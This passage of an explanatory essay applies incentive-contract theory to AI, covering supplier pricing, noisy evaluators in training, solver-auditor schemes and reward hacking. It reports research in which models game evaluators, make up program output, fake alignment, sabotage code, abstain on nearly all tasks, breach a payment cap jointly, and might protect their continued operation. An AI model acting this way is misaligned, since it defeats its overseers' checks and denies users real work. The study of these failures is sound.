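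Su also ran 240 trials with two real language models on 60 tasks, such as finding a common slot in several calendars. Half of the trials used a prompt tying the model's bonus and continued employment to success. With a fixed model and budget, verified success was 86.7% with this prompt and 90% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.62). The models made almost no false claims with either prompt.

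In the other half of the design, valuable tasks went to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, and every task got an external check and one retry after a failure. Verified success rose to 100%, but the cost was about 4.8 times that under neutral wording. Su's software chose the stronger model according to the value of the task, so no model earned anything through past performance, and the result doesn't show that models respond to incentives. Similarly, whatever a charity paid a struggling caller, it would get more pledges if it gave her a better telephone and a second try at each donor.

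The experiment also doesn't show that stated bonuses never matter. The models nearly always succeeded at three of the four kinds of task because they were so easy, so the result depends on 15 scheduling tasks. The paper also reports the same *p*-value, 0.008, for two different comparisons. Su acknowledges that "we cannot pay a language model", so the experiment tests only the wording of a promised payment.

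*EAIR* (2026) suggests that stated pressure can change behaviour. In 60 simulated business episodes with ten models, AI agents were allowed to pay a customer compensation up to a quarterly cap of $40. Mean payments were $62.83 under mild pressure to meet performance targets and $71.96 under strong pressure, but service success was 7.3% in both cases, so the higher payments brought no measured improvement. The strong condition changed the wording, the consequences shown on a dashboard and the manager's warnings together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In 47 of the 48 episodes that broke the cap, several agents broke it jointly through payments that were each within individual limits.

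If an operator made an assistant's resources and survival depend on its performance, as Su proposes, the threat of losing them would be a real penalty. Su warns that the threat might also give a capable system a reason to protect its continued operation. Su therefore proposes keeping early permissions low and making the assistant easy to reset.

### Paying the firm that runs the model

The supplier of a model is an agent in the ordinary economic sense. It has costs, it can turn down a contract, and it knows which model it used even when the buyer doesn't. The original trade-off therefore applies to it with little change.

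Suppliers commonly charge a fixed price per token. This is flat pay with respect to quality, so a supplier has a reason to use a cheaper model. It is also a piece rate for length. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that it can encourage wordy answers, while a subscription encourages the supplier to save on quality. The supplier also reports the token count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) explains that the user sees the word "Damascus" but not whether the model produced it as two tokens or more. The paper proposes charging per character, which the user can count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) would keep per-token pricing and have a trusted third party test for overcharging.

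Catching a secret switch of models is harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that users can't see the model's parameters or the hardware it runs on, and that a supplier may switch models for innocent reasons such as heavy demand. Differences in settings between honest suppliers can also look like a switch. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore accepts an audit only if its chance of flagging an honest supplier is at most 10%, then compares audits by their chance of exposing a dishonest one. These are the false alarm and catch probabilities again, but each now applies to a whole batch of responses.

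Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, propose paying for measured quality instead. An automated evaluator scores each text, and the payment depends on the score. The supplier never has to pay the buyer, which is the strict form of limited liability. Saig and colleagues later built on this work in their adaptive contracts with inspections.

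Suppose a better model costs the supplier 3 cents per text and passes the evaluator 60% of the time, while a cheaper one costs 1 cent and passes 50% of the time. At a flat price of 4 cents per text, the supplier earns 1 cent with the better model and 3 cents with the cheaper one. If the buyer pays only for texts that pass, the better model earns on average one more payment per ten texts but costs 2 cents more per text. To make the better model at least as profitable as the cheaper one, the buyer must pay at least 20 cents per pass, or 12 cents per text on average. If the cheaper model passed only 20% of the time, 5 cents per pass would be enough, and the average payment of 3 cents per text would just cover the cost of the better model.

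The payment depends more on the gap in performance between the models than on the difficulty of the task. Saig and colleagues found this with three sizes of Code Llama, a family of open programming models. The buyer had to pay more per success on the benchmark where the models passed more of the problems, because the largest model had a smaller lead there. When the buyer knew only an upper limit on the difference in costs, the payment for success rose by about 15%.

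Flat pay can still be the better choice. In the first version of the example, a buyer could pay a flat 1 cent per text, knowing that this gets them the cheaper model, and 50% of texts would pass. Performance pay costs 11 cents more per text and raises the pass rate by ten percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a passing text is worth more than $1.10.

Saig and colleagues computed three kinds of contract for conversations that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. Two of them paid nothing for the lowest scores, a base rate for those in the middle and extra for the highest, much like a salary with a bonus and a minimum standard. A noisy evaluator makes the models' scores harder to tell apart, and the buyer can make up for this by paying more. Paying more doesn't help if the supplier tunes a cheap model until it scores as well as the better one. The paper doesn't cover this kind of gaming, because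 it assumes the supplier chooses from a fixed set of models whose score patterns both sides know.

A supplier can also save money by letting a good model do less work. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a supplier that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens it spends on a problem. Each additional token raises accuracy by less than the one before. The buyer pays a share of the value of accurate answers.

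With invented values in their formulas, suppose the cheaper model can reach at most 40% accuracy and is worth running once the supplier's share exceeds 2%, while the better model can reach 80% and is worth running above 5%. The supplier prefers the cheaper model until its share reaches about 15%, then switches, and accuracy jumps from about 35% to 53%. The buyer does best by paying about 22%, because the extra tokens are worth the extra pay. If a model must use many tokens before it gives any useful answer, the supplier needs a larger share to meet the participation constraint, which requires that it at least break even.

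Buyers can leave too, and this can remove the incentive that performance pay gives a supplier to use a better model. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) consider a client who pays per success and stops after the first one, such as someone who needs a single proof. The supplier collects one payment however long the work takes, so it chooses the model with the lowest expected cost per success. In the benchmark data they use, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time at 8.05. The expected costs of one success are about 44 and 16, so the supplier prefers Claude 3.7 Sonnet whatever the client pays per success.

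Paying only if every task succeeds fails for a different reason. A client who leaves after the first failure never pays, so the supplier might as well keep its costs down. Velasevic and colleagues show that the contract with the smallest maximum payment instead ties payment to a running statistical test of which model the supplier is using. The test remains valid whenever the client decides to stop, so the supplier can't gain by guessing when that will be.

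## Training with evaluators that make mistakes

An evaluator can reject good work or pass bad work. In the pay contract, a true claim passes with probability 1 − *f* and a false one with probability 1 − *p*. Researchers who train AI models describe evaluators by the same two pass rates, one for correct work and one for incorrect work. The difference between them is

(1 − *f*) − (1 − *p*) = *p* − *f*

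Once callers lie about their failures, this difference determines how much a larger bonus adds to their motive to succeed. In training, it determines how strongly the reward favors correct work. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a rejection earns 0, correct work earns *p* − *f* more than incorrect work on average, where *p* and *f* are the probabilities that the evaluator passes correct and incorrect work. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect work equally often.

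Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the rates at which an evaluator rejects correct answers and passes wrong ones to correct training for its mistakes, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. On a set of mathematics problems, their rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report both results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. The index, which is one minus the two error rates, is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the language model.

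### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what the index does to a model during training. They sort a model's answers to a question into good and bad, and follow the bad share, *B*. When training scores answers against one another, *B* changes on average at a rate proportional to

−(*p* − *f*) × *B*²(1 − *B*)² / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only *p* − *f* can change the sign. If it is positive, bad answers die out. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. As long as the evaluator is better than chance, its errors affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. The slowdown can be large, though. If the evaluator never rejects a correct answer, ten times as much training eventually cuts the bad share a hundredfold. If it sometimes does, the same training cuts the bad share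 only tenfold.

Rad and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting the rewards while training a small Qwen model to write Python programs. The model's accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative. But training runs are finite, and errors still lowered the final score when the index was positive. Gupta and Joshi list scores of 20.8 with clean rewards and about 15 at an index of 0.3. The model did slightly worse when most of the errors were bad programs accepted than when most were good programs rejected.

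Lv and colleagues, also in that survey, reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves an index of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions, which makes the index zero, the model learned nothing. The theory was less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. The index was then 0.4, so the theory predicted only slower learning.

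Random errors can also lower the final success rate if the developer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Training then multiplies the odds of success by exp((*p* − *f*)/*w*), where *w* is the penalty weight. Suppose a model starts with a 1% success rate and *w* is 0.2. It ends up at 60% with a perfect evaluator, but at 11% with an evaluator whose index is 0.5, however long training continues. Halving the weight would exactly make up for the weaker evaluator, as long as the errors were random.

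A developer who knows both error rates can also correct the rewards. One method subtracts the pass rate for wrong answers from each reward, then divides by the difference between the pass rates for correct and wrong answers (*p* − *f*). If an evaluator passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a pass becomes worth about 1.17 and a rejection −0.5. A correct answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0, as they would with a perfect evaluator. But if the pass rates were 50% and 45%, a pass would be worth 11 and a rejection −9, so each update would depend mostly on chance. Cai and colleagues used corrections of this kind with real evaluators and scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than with the rule-based checker.

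### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A caller who knows which donors the charity never rings can safely lie about them, but she can't identify safe lies if the charity chooses whom to call back at random. An evaluator's errors can also be predictable or random. A model can learn to use a certain word if the evaluator passes every wrong answer that contains it, but it can't learn which wrong answers will pass if the evaluator passes one in five at random.

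Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, where a program can always compute the right answer, and built errors into the evaluator. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic rejections of correct work also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid being rejected. When the evaluator rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model started answering in Chinese.

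Systematically passing any answer that contained a particular word did more damage. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a clean evaluator. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. A model can put "Certainly" in front of sound arithmetic, but to include "python", it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output.

The plateau is a case of flat pay, because once nearly every output contains the word, nearly every output earns the same reward.

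Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how often the triggering phrase appeared at the start and whether answers that contained it tended to be better or worse than average. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. An evaluator that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one did less harm than one that accepted near misses on only one side, even though the one-sided evaluator passed fewer wrong answers at first. The one-sided evaluator probably pushed the model towards consistently high or low answers.

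An evaluator's error rate can mislead because it depends on what share of the bad outputs are gamed. The evaluator in the earlier training example passes 95% of true successes, 70% of gamed outputs and no honest failures. The starting model rarely games, so the evaluator passes only 0.7% of its bad outputs and the index is about 0.94. After training with a penalty weight of 0.1, most of the model's bad outputs are gamed, so the same evaluator passes 64% of them and the index falls to about 0.31.

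In the decimals experiment, using a perfect evaluator on one step in ten was enough to rescue the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

Similar failures occur with evaluators that nobody has sabotaged. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, the evaluator was a language model that tended to accept generic opening phrases. By the end, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

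But a systematic error doesn't always redirect training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on 250 short programming tasks from a public benchmark. The benchmark's original tests, about three per task, always accepted certain wrong programs. One group of runs used those tests for the reward, and the other used about 105 tests per task. Zhang registered the main comparisons in advance.

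The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Nearly half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger test set were actually wrong. The share of such programs didn't grow during training, though, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs.

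A likely reason is that each weak test let through mistakes specific to one task, so no model found a trick that worked everywhere, the way "Certainly" did. The models were small and trained for only 400 steps, so a larger model or a longer run might still find one. As a precaution that takes little compute, developers can sample a few programs from the untrained model and run both sets of tests on them. Zhang found that this predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong answers.

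### Training the auditor as well

A model trained against a fixed evaluator can eventually find the evaluator's blind spots. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* instead proposes training two models together, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that checks some of the answers. In the paper, a reward gives a model an "incentive" to do something if training on that reward makes the behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about the reward.

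Suppose the auditor checks a share *a* of answers, and a solver whose bad answer is caught gets *G* less than it would for a good one. A bad answer also brings the solver a gain, Ω, which stands for whatever in ordinary training favours persuasive but wrong answers. Training pushes the solver towards good answers if *aG* is greater than Ω.

The auditor earns *C* for catching a bad answer, loses *L* if it audits a good one, and pays *h* for every audit. If a share *q* of answers are good, training pushes it to audit more when (1 − *q*)*C* − *qL* is greater than *h*. Neither model has a reason to change when

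*a* = Ω / *G*  and  *q* = (*C* − *h*) / (*C* + *L*)

As in the inspection game, the solver's rewards therefore determine how often the auditor checks, and the auditor's rewards determine how often the solver is right. With invented values of 2 for *G*, 0.5 for Ω, 1 for *C*, 0.5 for *L* and 0.1 for *h*, the auditor checks 25% of answers and 60% are good. Doubling *G* halves the checking rate but leaves the share of good answers at 60%. Increasing *C* to 4 raises that share to about 87%.

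Audits that make mistakes deter less. If an audit condemns 90% of bad answers and 30% of good ones, the condition for the solver becomes *a*(0.9 − 0.3)*G* > Ω, where *a*(0.9 − 0.3) is again *p* − *f*. The auditor then has to check about 42% of answers to deter as much as an error-free auditor who checks 25%.

Two models that learn by small steps may never settle at these rates and can cycle around them. The principal wouldn't want to stay there anyway, because it would prefer good answers with no audits. But with fixed rewards, the solver would drift back towards bad answers once the audits stopped. The paper therefore changes the rewards while the models are still learning.

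In each round, its controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains the solver and then the auditor, and scores the results on new tasks according to what the principal wants. A correct program that the auditor does not flag scores 1, a caught error 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1. The controller then favours sets that have scored well recently, while still trying the others.

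Both models in the main experiment were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor either wrote a single test that it expected the program to fail or accepted the program. The paper counts every wrong program the solver submits as a hallucination. Over 80 rounds, hallucinations fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all samples on held-out tasks. The best comparison run, which kept one set of rewards throughout, ended at 59.8%. The paper's headline reduction of 52% is the difference between the two final rates, relative to the comparison run.

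In that comparison run, the fixed rewards became a problem as the solver improved. The auditor had less to catch, and about halfway through it was letting 99.7% of programs pass. The solver got 1 for a correct program, −1 for a caught error, and 0.1 for either an uncaught error or abstaining. If the auditor caught half of all errors, attempting a task would beat abstaining only if the solver had at least a 38% chance of success. With no auditor, guessing would never earn the solver less than abstaining.

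Each method was trained only once, so the headline result could be due to luck. The controller's final estimates for the eight sets of rewards were also nearly identical, and the set used in the failed comparison run ranked third. The gain, if it is real, may therefore have come from varying the rewards rather than from finding a good set.

The improvement also carried over only partly to a separate benchmark of 400 programming problems. The solver submitted wrong programs for 56.75% of them, compared with 84% for a run that rewarded both models only with zeros and ones. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems than that run, and it scored lower than the untrained model on the principal's own scale.

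An untested proposal in the same paper addresses the auditor's falling incentive differently. A judge would review every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. An auditor that flagged nothing would then lose reward when the judge found errors it had missed. This resembles the charity mixing a few known fakes into the pledges it sends to an outside checking firm.

### Paying for "I don't know"

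The solver mostly abstained on tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed 86% of the validation tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all validation tasks. A simpler way of rewarding abstention led the solver to decline almost everything. In a separate run, the researchers trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining. It ended up declining 97.5% of the validation tasks and all 400 problems in the separate benchmark. This didn't happen in the main solver-only run, which gave no reward for abstaining.

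The 0.1 reward for abstaining is like the flat contract in a menu, which productive agents also take if it pays too well. But an agent who compared expected payoffs would still attempt any task with more than a 10% chance of success. The solver from the main experiment succeeded on 42% of tasks when forced to attempt them all, so the second solver probably had a better than 10% chance on many tasks, and the reward doesn't by itself explain why it gave up on nearly all of them.

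During training, the habit of abstaining may have spread from hard tasks to easy ones. When every attempt at a task fails, abstaining always scores best. Because abstaining is the same short output on every task, a model that learns it on hard tasks can easily repeat it on tasks it could have solved.

Many tests have the opposite problem, because they give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *q* then gains by guessing whenever *q* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring rewards models for bluffing, and proposed stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses *k* and "I don't know" scores 0, answering pays when

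*q* − (1 − *q*)*k* > 0, or *q* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

These thresholds assume that the evaluator is always right. If the penalty is 3 but the evaluator passes half of all wrong answers, a wrong answer loses only 1 on average, and answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence instead of 75%. If the evaluator also rejects 20% of correct answers, a correct answer earns only 0.2 on average, and the threshold rises to about 83%. If it rejects 25% or more, even a model that is certain of its answer gains nothing by giving it. Similarly, a caller has no financial reason to report a real pledge when false alarms cost her more on average than the bonus is worth.

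### Whether finite evaluation makes gaming inevitable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that better evaluators can't solve the problem. They claim that any optimised AI agent will neglect whatever its evaluator leaves out, and they base this on five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
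2. The evaluator measures fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
5. When an agent uses several tools, pairs of tools add new dimensions of quality.

The main result uses only the first four and Wang and Huang's assumption that the agent behaves as if it gave some weight to the evaluator's reward and the rest to the principal's real goals. Measured dimensions count toward both, but unmeasured ones count only toward the principal's goals, so the agent puts too little effort into them.

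This is the multitasking problem again, as Wang and Huang acknowledge, and it concerns neglect rather than false reports. The result depends mostly on the assumption about weights. The third axiom is only that evaluation affects behaviour, which doesn't imply that unmeasured work suffers. If checking a program's output led an AI model to plan more carefully, parts of the program that nobody checked might improve too. Wang and Huang's formal model excludes this by making each dimension depend only on the effort devoted to it.

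The second axiom also assumes more than it appears to. An evaluator that can measure only three dimensions at a time could choose three at random for each output. Every dimension would then affect the expected reward, just as the charity can deter lies about every donor without calling them all. The axiom is most convincing for dimensions that no one has thought of or knows how to measure, because random selection can't cover them.

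The result also doesn't show how large the loss is. Suppose all dimensions matter equally, quality rises with the square root of effort, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluator's reward and the principal's goals. If the evaluator measures half of the dimensions and rewards each at its true value, the agent spends 80% of its effort on them. The principal still gets about 95% of the best possible result.

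The fifth axiom also supports the claim that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools. If every pair of tools adds a dimension, ten tools have at least 55 dimensions and a hundred have at least 5,050. An evaluator that covered five dimensions per tool would measure 91% of the 55 but only 10% of the 5,050. Wang and Huang assume that evaluating each dimension takes at least a fixed amount of resources, but one test of the finished work might cover many pairs at once.

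They then conclude that the distortion must grow as coverage falls. Their own model doesn't support this step, as the same example shows:

| Share of dimensions measured | Loss compared with the best possible result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0% | 0% |

If nothing is measured, the agent gets flat pay and follows the principal's goals to the extent that it has adopted them. Measuring a few dimensions draws some effort away from the others, but those few can take up only so much effort. The loss could grow if the evaluator put a much larger reward on the few dimensions it still measured. Wang and Huang's assumptions therefore imply that the agent will neglect unmeasured dimensions, but not that the neglect will keep getting worse.

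### When models game the tests

Gaming also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, passes 30 by cheating and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if testers count the cheats as failures, 57% if they discard them and 70% if they count them as successes.

METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in every case.

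*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that some models game tasks unprompted, in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrower programming tasks.

Models can also learn gaming from one another. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Khalifa and colleagues in which developers first trained six models on examples of another model's work, only 1.2% of which contained gaming. Two of the six began to game within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. As in the earlier example, where gaming started at 1%, a rare behaviour can become dominant if it earns enough reward.

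*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims and attempt to sabotage code. Further safety training improved its behaviour in ordinary conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

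Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. The lesson it learned seems to have depended on whether cheating counted as breaking the rules. Zhang notes that the wrong programs in the leaky-tests experiment looked like honest attempts, so rewarding them might not cause the same wider misbehaviour, though the experiment didn't test this.

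Under the pay contract, misconduct does not spread from one kind to others in this way, because a caller who gets away with inventing a pledge costs the charity a bonus but is otherwise unchanged. In a learned system, each rewarded act of gaming can alter later behaviour, so preventing it during training is worth more than the reward saved. But penalising the gaming that a detector catches can also make gaming harder to detect, because training then favours gaming the detector misses.
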